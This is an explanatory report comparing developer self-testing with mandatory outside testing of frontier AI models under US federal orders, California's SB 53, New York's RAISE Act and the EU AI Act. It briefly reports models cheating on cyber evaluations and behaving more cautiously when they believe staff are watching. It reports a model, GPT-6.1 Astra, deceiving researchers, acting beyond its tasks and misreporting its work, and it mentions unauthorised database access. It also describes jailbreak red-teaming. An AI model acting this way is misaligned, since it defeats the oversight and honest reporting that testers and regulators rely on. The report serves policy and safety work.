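# Mandatory outside testing versus developer self-testing in AI law

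## Who tests an AI model, and what the law can require

Companies that build large AI models test them before release, and often afterwards, to find out whether a model could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, or might act against the wishes of the people running it. For most of the field's short history, this testing was voluntary. Several governments now regulate it, and their laws differ on who should do it. Some let the developer test its own model and report the results. This is called self-testing, and it includes work by contractors under the developer's direction. Other laws bring in an outsider, who may be a private auditor, a licensed evaluator or a government agency.

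Most of these laws concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems. US state laws define them as models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) prefer to define them by performance, counting a system as frontier while it is within a year of the best available. They argue that capability tracks risk more closely than training computation does.

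### What testing involves

A model evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, known as a capability evaluation, or of what it tends to do. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests hacking ability on "cyber ranges", which are simulated computer networks. The evaluators give the model a goal, such as finding a protected piece of data, and leave it to work alone over many steps. One range reproduces a 32-step attack on a company's network, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. The technology news site The Decoder reported that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the US company Anthropic, finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and a later version in 6 of 10.

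A model's test score depends partly on the tester's choices. Evaluators usually limit how much computing power a model can use during a test, and AISI has shown that raising the limit changes the capability they measure. In July 2026, AISI also reported that models cheated in every one of its cyber capability evaluations, so a tester who looks only at the final score can misread what happened.

Red-teaming is a model evaluation in which testers deliberately attack a model to find out how someone could make it fail or cause harm. President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defined it as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities, often in a controlled environment and in collaboration with the developer. Testers usually target the model's safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitors meant to stop it from giving dangerous help. A technique that gets past these safeguards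 is called a jailbreak.

FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) describes an outside test of leading models from four companies. FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, ran the same attacks on each model under the same conditions. It then estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a "universal" jailbreak, one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field such as biology or hacking. The estimate for the weakest model was $58. The team found no universal jailbreak for the two strongest models and estimated that finding one would probably cost more than $14,000.

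A successful attack proves that a system has a weakness, but a failed attack is much weaker evidence that it has none, since a better attacker might still succeed. FAR.AI makes this point about its own results. In December 2025, AISI reported that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. However, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose fortyfold between two models released six months apart.

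### Three jobs under one name

"Independent testing" can mean that an outsider tests the model in these ways. People also use the phrase for two jobs that can be done without using the model. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a company followed the law or its own published rules. In an adequacy assessment, an outsider judges whether the company's safety measures are good enough, whatever its own rules require.

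These rules are usually set out in a frontier AI framework, the document in which a developer explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Twelve companies had published one by May 2025, according to *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The paper describes how an outsider could check that a company follows its framework. The reviewer might start with organisation charts and published policies, then move on to internal reports and staff interviews, and in the most intrusive reviews inspect code and monitoring systems. The reviewer can apply the framework as written, or first break it down into a list of controls and check each one. Homewood and colleagues call this a "review" when the company volunteers for it, and an "audit" when it checks compliance with legal duties, which is usually more formal. They treat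 the quality of the framework itself as a separate subject and do not cover it.

An invented example shows how much the two verdicts can differ. A developer called Larkfield publishes a framework that commits it to testing each new model before release with 200 multiple-choice questions about dangerous biology. If the model answers more than 80 per cent correctly, Larkfield will add a filter that blocks such requests. The head of safety must sign the result. Larkfield's next model scores 71 per cent, the head of safety signs, and the company releases the model without the filter. An auditor finds the answer sheets, recalculates the score, checks the date of the signature and gives Larkfield a pass.

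An adequacy assessor would first ask why Larkfield chose that test. A model can do badly on examination questions and still talk a novice through a laboratory procedure, correcting mistakes along the way, and the framework doesn't test for that ability. Nobody at Larkfield can explain the 80 per cent figure. The framework also ignores models that the company uses only internally. The assessor concludes that a dangerous model could pass every step, so Larkfield fails the assessment. Finding out whether this particular model is dangerous would still require testing it.

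Compliance audits are still useful because outsiders, and many of a company's own staff, otherwise have little way of knowing whether it keeps its promises. Homewood and colleagues also cite research from other fields in which employees performed better when they expected an audit. But auditing a company against its own promises gives it a reason to promise little, since an ambitious framework is harder to comply with. Brundage and colleagues therefore say that auditing needs meaningful standards to audit against.

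Those standards are immature. Krywko reported in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* (September 2026) that the field has no agreed standard for a rigorous audit. Outsiders can still assess adequacy. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve companies' published frameworks against a common set of criteria. But the scores depend on which criteria the assessors chose, so a company could dispute its score on grounds that would not apply to a missing signature.

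Brundage and colleagues point out that risk comes from a company's computing hardware, security and decision-making as well as from the model itself, and that a model can do harm inside the company without ever reaching a customer. An evaluator who sees only the finished model would miss much of this risk.

Illinois has enacted a law requiring a yearly outside audit of developers' compliance. In July 2026, the Massachusetts Senate passed a provision that would instead require independent evaluators to test the most capable models for catastrophic risk (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*). The provision is part of an economic development bill, and the House version has no AI provisions. As of early December, negotiators had not agreed on a text, and the bill will die unless the legislature passes one by the end of the session on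 5 January 2027.

### The possible testers

The developer knows its model best and has full access to it, but it also has a product to sell. Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on companies' safety teams to narrow their work or sign off early so that a launch can go ahead. They add that even well-intentioned developers cannot foresee every risk of what they build. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had handled human red-teaming more safely than an earlier model. OpenAI had built the model, run the test and chosen the comparison.

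Krywko describes newer work by Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory, whose researchers kept the tasks the same and varied whom the model believed it was dealing with. Models tended to answer more cautiously when they believed they were dealing with staff of AI laboratories. The effect was small on average, but if it carries over to safety testing, it would make a developer's own results look better than they should.

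A developer can also hire a contractor or invite an outside group to test its model. This adds expertise and an outside perspective, but the developer usually controls the terms. Brundage and colleagues found that such work is mostly done under bespoke contracts that the public rarely sees, and that developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and what is published. The company also normally makes the final judgement. In September 2026, for example, Anthropic rated the risk from its model Claude Fable 5.1 in automated AI research as low, and noted that tests by METR, a nonprofit evaluator, were consistent with that rating.

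Unlike a contractor, a licensed private body, often called an independent verification organisation (IVO), holds a licence or designation from a government, which can presumably withdraw it. Candidates for such outside work include accounting firms, specialist evaluators such as METR, security auditors and law firms. Few have every skill the job needs, and Homewood and colleagues suggest pairing a large accounting firm with an evaluation firm. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a US advocacy group, warned in *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) that a badly designed system of outside assessors could miss the most serious risks, or protect AI companies more than it protects the public.

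Government bodies also test models. According to Brundage and colleagues, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then fixed. A public agency does not depend on the developer for fees, but it may lack the staff and speed to do all the work, which is one reason Brundage and colleagues want private auditors as well.

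Some researchers assess models without the developer's invitation. Anyone with an account can probe a model on sale, and anyone can read what a developer publishes about it. For example, Simula's researchers ran no tests of their own for *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. They examined how transparent and verifiable Anthropic's technical report on two models was, and compared it with four of the company's earlier reports and with others from OpenAI and Google. Brundage and colleagues say most outside assessment today rests on public information and public products. They also want safe harbours, rules that would shield good-faith researchers from legal liability. Uninvited researchers are free to say what they like, but they usually cannot see a model before its release or a safety team's internal records.

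### Five questions to put to a testing law

Two laws can both promise "independent testing" and have little else in common. Five questions bring out the differences.

1. Who tests?
2. What do they test: the model, the company's compliance, or the adequacy of its safety measures?
3. Who chooses the tester, and who pays?
4. Who sees the result before anyone has redacted it?
5. What follows a bad finding?

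A company that picks and pays its own auditor can shop around for a lenient one. A developer has good reason to keep some details secret, such as how to defeat its safeguards, but it can also use the power to remove those details to hide embarrassing ones. Homewood and colleagues consider several responses to non-compliance. The mildest delays nothing, while stronger ones hold back certain steps in development or release until the company fixes the problem. A law could add a fine or a duty to publish, or it could leave the matter to the company.

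### The 2023 executive order

The first US federal attempt to make developers disclose safety tests relied on self-testing. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. It invoked the Defense Production Act, which lets the president demand information from industry for national defence, and directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by making it much easier for non-experts to build biological weapons. Until the Commerce Department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. CIO Dive reported that an administration official told reporters they believed no system then on the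 market would meet the threshold.

Companies had to describe how they protected their training runs and model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). They also had to report how their models performed in red-team tests based on guidance from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal standards agency. Until that guidance existed, they had to include "the results of any red-team testing that the company has conducted" on four subjects: biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software to influence events, and self-replication. This interim rule did not require companies to run any tests, so a company that had never looked for a danger in one of these areas had nothing to report about it.

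The developer tested its own model. No outsider had to take part, so the company chose the tester and paid for the testing. The federal government received the results. The reporting provision set no consequence for a bad result, although officials could use the results to decide whether to act.

The Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey, sent on 26 January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. That September it proposed a permanent system in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have reported every quarter on what they had done and what they planned for the next six months, and the department would have kept the information, including test results, confidential.

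President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, through Executive Order 14148, the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The administration considered the reporting duty too burdensome and bad for innovation, according to CIO Dive. It partly changed course after April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview, the model that AISI had tried on its cyber ranges, because the model was skilled at finding and exploiting software flaws. A new order in June set up voluntary government testing of new models, and its text rules out reading that framework as authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). California's binding disclosure law was already in force by then.

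## California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act: developers test themselves and disclose

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which borrows most of its wording from the Californian law, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Both laws leave the testing of a model to the company that built it and require the company to publish an account of what it did.

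### What a developer has to publish

SB 53 has two tiers of developer. A "frontier developer" is anyone who has trained a frontier model or started to, and later fine-tuning counts towards the computing threshold that defines such a model. A "large frontier developer" is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue of more than $500 million in the previous year. Most of the duties fall on large developers. New York uses the same tiers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes that a company which only builds products on somebody else's model belongs to neither tier.

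The central duty is to write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework. SB 53 lists ten subjects the framework must address, including the thresholds a developer uses to decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, the safeguards it applies in response, the security of its model weights, and the risks from models it uses internally. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons for the change within 30 days.

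SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. To count, the incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. The law prescribes no test for these dangers and sets no passing score. It requires testing only indirectly, because the framework must describe how the developer assesses its models, and the developer must follow it. This still goes further than the interim rule in President Biden's executive order, which required no tests.

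A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model. Every frontier developer must include basic facts such as the model's intended uses. A large developer must also summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the part outside evaluators played. Developers can put all this in a system card, the technical report companies often publish with a new model.

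Developers also give the state some information in confidence. Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule. All frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

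The definition of an incident is narrow. A stolen model or a loss of control counts only if it leads to death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring can count even if nobody is hurt, but only if the episode shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. Developers will therefore rarely have to report a bad test result as an incident.

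### A lawful answer of "not at all"

SB 53 mentions outside evaluators in two places, but neither requires a developer to use one. The framework must describe the developer's approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. The transparency report must summarise "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". New York's RAISE Act repeats both provisions almost word for word.

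Larkfield, the invented developer with the biology examination, might say in its framework that it decides case by case whether to invite outside evaluators. If it then invites nobody and reports that nobody took part, it has complied with the law. If it had promised an outside test of every model, skipping one would have been a violation.

*The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, an essay on the online forum LessWrong, criticizes New York's law for leaving the use of outside evaluators almost entirely to the developer, and argues for mandatory independent assessment. Disclosure may still put some pressure on developers, since a company that reports no outside evaluators can expect questions if its rivals list several. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, too short a time to tell how much this pressure matters.

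### What keeps the reports honest

SB 53 bans any frontier developer from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. It also bans large developers from making such statements about whether they have followed their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

The ban prohibits lying about a test but does not require the test to be rigorous. Larkfield could truthfully report its model's score on the biology examination, and readers might not realise how little the score proves.

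Employees are the people most likely to discover a false statement by a developer. SB 53 protects those whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. The developer may not stop them from telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the law, or that a catastrophic risk poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates on any investigation to the person who made the report.

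An employee who sues over retaliation has to show only that speaking up probably contributed to the punishment. The company must then produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway. These protections cover employees, so they presumably leave out the staff of an outside evaluator working under contract.

Only the attorney general can sue for the law's civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the revenue threshold, one maximum penalty is about 0.2 per cent of annual revenue. The penalty clause applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that publishes a false statement breaks the law but cannot be fined under that clause.

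Developers may also redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must explain each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the redacted material for five years. But SB 53 does not require them to send the full version to the state.

The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that the law has "no systematic way to verify compliance". It expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. The group also quotes Newsom as saying the bill "does a little, not enough".

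### Where New York differs

California and New York require nearly identical frameworks and transparency reports. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* describes them as identical, but New York requires the framework to describe the developer's practices "in detail". The laws differ more in reporting and enforcement.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
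|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from a reasonable belief that one has occurred |
| Who receives the report | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one |
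| Whistleblower rules | Yes | None in the act |

The RAISE Act doesn't protect whistleblowers, though other laws may. This matters when no outside party checks developers' statements, because the people best placed to report a false one have less protection.

New York's office is stronger than anything SB 53 set up. Developers fund it through a levy, and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* presents it as an advance on California. The office can write rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements, so it could presumably ask developers for more detail about who tested a model and how. Its power to order an outside test is much more doubtful, because the act mentions only reporting and publication.

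Large developers must also file a disclosure statement with the office before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York. The act requires the statement to include names, addresses, owners and contacts, but nothing about safety tests, so the requirement is only a little like a licence.

### How the outside audits dropped out

Both states first considered mandatory audits. In 2024, California's legislature passed Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. It covered models that cost at least $100 million in computing power to train. Developers would have had to write safety plans, keep the ability to shut their models down and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year to check their compliance. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk cautiously supported it, according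 to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024).

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. The Office of the Governor's *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) noted that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Newsom objected mainly to which systems the bill covered. He argued that a law aimed only at large and expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", as the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024) reported. He also objected that it applied strict standards to even the most basic uses of a large model, whether or not the setting was risky. He did not give the bill's audits as a reason for the veto.

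Newsom then convened a group of experts, whose final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), based its principles on the phrase "trust but verify" and recommended third-party assessments. In July 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described amendments to SB 53 that would have followed this advice by requiring a yearly outside audit of developers' compliance with their own safety protocols. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The version Newsom signed that September does not include it.

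New York's bill lost its audit requirement earlier in the process. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was introduced*, the March 2025 version required annual independent audits, with a redacted report for the attorney general, and protected employees who raised concerns. Neither provision was in the bill the legislature passed in June. The audits had drawn objections about cost and effectiveness, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill*.

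The June text was still tougher than the final law. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)*, a copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, shows that developers would have had to record their tests in enough detail for third parties to replicate them. They could not have released a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Penalties would have reached $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025, and in March 2026 she signed amendments that replaced it with the present text. The amendments removed the duty to keep replicable records and the ban on unreasonably risky releases. Neither state's law now forbids a developer to release a model that has done badly in the developer's own tests, unless the developer's framework does.

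Legislators have since returned to audits. Illinois has enacted a yearly audit requirement, and California passed separate laws on AI auditors in 2026. The New York State Legislature's *A. 11636* (2026), introduced in July, would add a yearly audit by a "third party verifier" to the RAISE Act. The verifier would see unredacted documents and check whether the developer had followed its framework, whether its redactions were proper, and whether its public statements matched the findings. Developers could choose their own verifier until 2029 and would then have to use one accredited by the state. They could not make payment depend on the result. This would still be a compliance audit, so Larkfield could pass it despite its poor examination.

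### The case for self-testing

A developer's staff know how they trained the model, what earlier versions did and where the safeguards are likely to be weak. They can test partly trained versions over several months, whereas an outsider often sees a nearly finished model shortly before release. If the staff find a problem, they can retrain the model, add a safeguard or cancel the launch without first convincing a regulator. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report, accepts part of this argument, saying that frontier companies hold much of the relevant technical expertise and that SB 53 therefore lets them design their own risk management.

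In R Street Institute's *Coalition Urges New York Lawmakers to Avoid Heavy-Handed AI Mandates*, a coalition opposed to the RAISE Act argued that AI improves through rapid testing and refinement, which fits badly with fixed requirements before release. It warned that developers might spend so much time on outdated checklists that consumers would end up less safe. This is a fair warning about rigid rules, but it has less force against an outside evaluator who can change the tests as models change.

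OpenAI provided good evidence for self-testing in September 2026, when it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company had expected a major improvement over GPT-6 Astra, especially on tasks done without human help. In internal tests, however, the model tried to deceive OpenAI's researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety, said it had done worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, one of whether it stayed within what the user had authorised and the other of whether it truthfully reported what it had done (Kanchwala, 2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*). OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it would not release the model, because it "didn't quite meet the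 bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

The developer found the problem before any customer had the model, and gave up a planned launch because of it. It was also well placed to compare the model with its predecessor. But this is a single decision by a company that set its own standard. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier the same month and two other models the week before, so it already had new products to sell. A company falling behind its rivals might have decided differently.

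Outsiders also cannot know how often a developer sees similar results and releases the model anyway. SB 53 is of limited help because it requires a transparency report only when a company releases a model. The law therefore did not require OpenAI to publish the test results for a model it withheld.

### "Grading their own homework"

Critics of self-testing often say it lets developers grade their own homework. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees warned in an open letter that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quoted this passage in its analysis of SB 1047. These incentives can matter even when everything a developer publishes is true, because the same company decides what level of danger is acceptable, designs the test, interprets the score and writes the summary. A team working to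 a launch date can give itself the benefit of the doubt at each step.

After the veto of SB 1047, Senator Wiener said in a statement that voluntary commitments from industry "are not enforceable". SB 53, which Wiener also wrote, partly solves that problem by making a company liable for breaking its own published commitments, though the company still decides what to commit to.

The Carnegie report defends SB 53 as a way to collect evidence, because AI changes so fast that early rules may lock in bad policy, while waiting may expose the public to serious harm. The law requires companies to disclose their practices and the evidence behind them, and government bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims. Newsom's expert group had proposed this "trust but verify" approach.

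SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they say. It gives officials documents to read, incident reports to review and the power to sue, but no power to test a model or send someone else to do it. Ziosi and colleagues acknowledge that the law is only a first step. They say California still has to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", meaning enough capable people and organisations to check what developers claim. They add that the state has to prepare for AI that can fully automate AI research, and make sure the government hears enough about serious incidents.

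The last of these needs follows from SB 53's narrow definition of a critical safety incident. The report mentions models that have gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Such a break-in would not obviously count if it injured nobody and caused no catastrophic damage, unless the model had also deceived its developer to get around its controls.

Some basic choices remain open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed a framework must be and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment led the writing of the report. One of the other writers has since joined the Office of Emergency Services, which reviews the incidents, and another has joined Anthropic, which the law regulates. From 1 January 2027, the office must publish yearly, anonymised summaries of the incidents it has reviewed.

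## The EU AI Act: self-assessment, notified bodies and external evaluators

The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024. It covers far more of the AI market than the laws of California and New York, and its fines are much larger, but like them it leaves most assessment to the company that builds the technology, which the Act calls the provider. One set of rules applies to AI systems used for sensitive purposes, such as marking exams or recognising faces. Another applies to the general-purpose models that many of those systems run on. Private certifiers have a role only under the first set. Under the second, a voluntary code of practice provides for independent evaluators.

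### Providers that certify their own systems

An AI system can be high-risk under the Act because it has a use listed in Annex III or because it is part of a product that EU law already regulates for safety, such as a medical device or a lift. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections.

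The provider of a high-risk system must complete a conformity assessment before selling it, to show that the system meets the Act's requirements. Under Article 43, the provider carries out this assessment alone in seven of the eight areas in Annex III, through a procedure called internal control.

Suppose a company sells software that marks school exams. Under internal control, its staff check that the company's quality management system meets the Act's requirements. They then use the technical documentation to check whether the software satisfies the rules on risk management, training data, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. Finally, they confirm that the software's design process and the plan for monitoring it after sale match the documentation. The company signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and enters it in an EU database. No outsider has to look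 at the software before it goes on sale, though a national authority can later demand the documents and order changes.

The provider also decides whether its system is high-risk. Article 6(3) lets it conclude that a system in one of the listed areas poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. The provider must write down its reasoning and register the system. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments to the Act, reduced the information the provider has to register, but authorities can still ask for the reasoning.

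The EU provider has to meet requirements that legislators wrote, whereas a Californian developer follows its own framework, but the EU provider still decides for itself whether it has met them.

### When a notified body comes in

Biometrics is the exception. A notified body, a private certifier authorised by an EU government, may have to assess systems that identify people at a distance, categorise them by their physical features, or infer their emotions.

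Even providers of biometric systems can often avoid using a notified body. Providers can show that they meet the Act's requirements by following harmonised standards, which European standards organisations write at the Commission's request, or "common specifications", which the Commission can issue when standards are missing. A biometrics provider that has fully applied these standards or specifications may choose between internal control and a notified body. It must use a notified body if they do not exist or if it has applied them only in part.

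The provider normally picks the notified body. The body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it has access to the training and test data. If the body is not satisfied with the provider's tests, it must run its own. It can ask for the trained model and its parameters only when every other reasonable way of checking has failed. It then issues or refuses a certificate, and carries out periodic audits. When the customer is a police, immigration or asylum authority, a public supervisor takes the notified body's place. The provider remains responsible for compliance after certification, though the notified body may also be liable.

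AI in regulated products follows the procedure in the existing product law, with the AI Act's requirements added. Many medical devices already need a notified body under that law. The 2026 amendments make clear that adding an AI safety component does not by itself force a manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product law lets manufacturers certify themselves when they follow harmonised standards, they can still do so, provided they also follow standards or specifications covering the AI requirements.

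The amendments also prevent some providers from choosing their own notified body. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, now supervises most systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model. If such a system needs an outside assessment, the Commission assigns the work to a notified body and the provider pays for it. This rule could apply to an AI company that sold emotion-recognition software based on its own model.

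None of these assessments is compulsory yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the European Union postponed them because the standards and the national arrangements for supervision and conformity assessment were late.

| High-risk system | Who assesses it before sale | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, except biometrics | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
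| Annex III, biometrics | The provider, if it has fully applied standards or common specifications; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in regulated products | Whoever the product law requires | 2 August 2028 |

The delay affects who will assess these biometric systems. If the rules had started on time, every provider would have needed a notified body, because there were no standards or common specifications to follow. By December 2027 the standards may be ready, and providers that follow them will be able to certify their own systems. Systems already on the market by the new dates will mostly be exempt from the rules until their design changes significantly.

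The Commission can extend the notified-body procedure to the other seven areas of Annex III. It must first consider how well internal control prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for more work.

### General-purpose models: a duty to test, but no named tester

Notified bodies do not certify general-purpose models. The Act places extra duties on providers of those models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm from the capabilities of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws.

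Article 55 requires these providers to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods. As part of the evaluation, they must conduct and document adversarial testing, also called red-teaming. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against theft.

Article 55 does not specify who must carry out the tests. Recital 114, a paragraph in the Act's preamble, mentions both internal testing and independent external testing, as appropriate. Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties of their own. A provider that did all its testing in-house could therefore argue that it had complied.

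Article 55 still goes further than SB 53 because it directly requires testing. The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted for the AI Office with comments from companies, researchers and campaign groups.

### The external-evaluator rule, step by step

The final *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* appeared in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, requires a signatory to complete a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The assessment must cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. The signatory must also look for other risks.

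Appendix 3.5 requires the signatory, in addition to running its own tests, to ensure that "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test the model for each systemic risk. The evaluators must have expertise in the risk, experience evaluating models and suitable information security, and they must agree to protect any commercial secrets they will see. The signatory appoints them. The list of qualifications does not cover who pays them or what other work they do for the signatory.

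The first exemption covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an earlier model, called the safe reference model. The signatory checks two sets of conditions.

1. It chooses a reference model. This must either have been on the market before the code's publication or have passed a full risk assessment that the signatory reported to the AI Office. The signatory must know the model well, which the code assumes if it built the model itself. For anyone else's model, it would need all the information a full assessment requires, including the model's parameters. It must also have no other good reason to think the reference model's risks unacceptable.
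2. It compares the new model with the reference model. The new one must not create a materially different way for the harm to happen. Its scores on relevant, up-to-date benchmarks must be no higher, apart from a negligible margin of error or a minor gain that adds no material risk. No known difference in design, behaviour or safeguards may materially increase the risk.

The signatory makes this comparison itself and must leave a safety margin for uncertainty. If the reference model later loses its status, the signatory has six months to find another or complete the parts of the assessment it skipped.

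Larkfield, the invented developer, could use the exemption for a smaller and cheaper version of its main model if that version scored lower on every relevant benchmark and kept the same safeguards. A new flagship that did clearly better at biology would need outside testing for biological risk, though perhaps not for manipulation, because the exemption applies to each risk separately. Larkfield could not rely on its multiple-choice examination unless it was still among the best available benchmarks.

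The exemption makes sense for small variations on a model that outsiders have already examined closely. But a model released before July 2025 can serve as the reference even if no outsider tested it. This gap matters less as models improve, because few new flagship models will score as low as those of mid-2025.

The second exemption applies when a signatory cannot appoint a qualified evaluator. The signatory must have started looking early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, and promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It may then go ahead without one, but must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable. Appendix 3.5 does not explain what counts as a serious offer, so a company might try to claim this exemption after offering terms that deterred evaluators. The code's requirements on access and resources would be the best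 argument against that claim.

Those requirements are detailed. Samwald and colleagues list four things that evaluators must receive, whether they work for the signatory or outside it:

- **Access to the model.** Where appropriate, this includes the model's internal activity, its raw outputs and its written reasoning. It also includes the version with the fewest safeguards, so that refusals do not hide what the model can do.
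- **Information**, such as the instructions the developer gives the model, relevant training data and earlier test results.
- **Time.** The code suggests that at least 20 business days is appropriate for most risks and methods.
- **Resources**, including enough computing power for long or repeated tests, and engineers to help fix bugs that might make the model look less capable than it is.

Signatories may not store or analyse the inputs and outputs of external tests without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise a company could study the questions and train its next model to do well on them.

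The code contains much less about the effect of the results. An outside evaluator who finds a serious danger cannot block the release, because the signatory still decides whether the risk is acceptable. However, a signatory that used no outside evaluator must explain in its report to the AI Office which exemption applied. Larkfield's answer of "not at all", which is lawful in California, would not be enough under the code.

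These outside evaluators test the model but do not audit the company. The signatory itself reviews its safety framework at least once a year, checking whether it followed the framework and whether the framework is good enough. But the AI Office, unlike the state of California, must receive an unredacted copy of the framework within five business days of its approval.

### How a voluntary code gains legal weight

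Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act lets providers rely on a code to demonstrate compliance if the Commission has judged it adequate, as it did with this one in August 2025. Signatories can cite measures that the regulator has already reviewed, and the Commission must take commitments made in a code into account when it sets a fine.

This protection is limited because, according to the code itself, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Codes of practice also give no "presumption of conformity", the stronger protection that harmonised standards provide, according to the preamble to the 2026 amendments. The amendments also removed the Commission's power to approve this kind of code by a formal legal act and so give it general validity across the EU.

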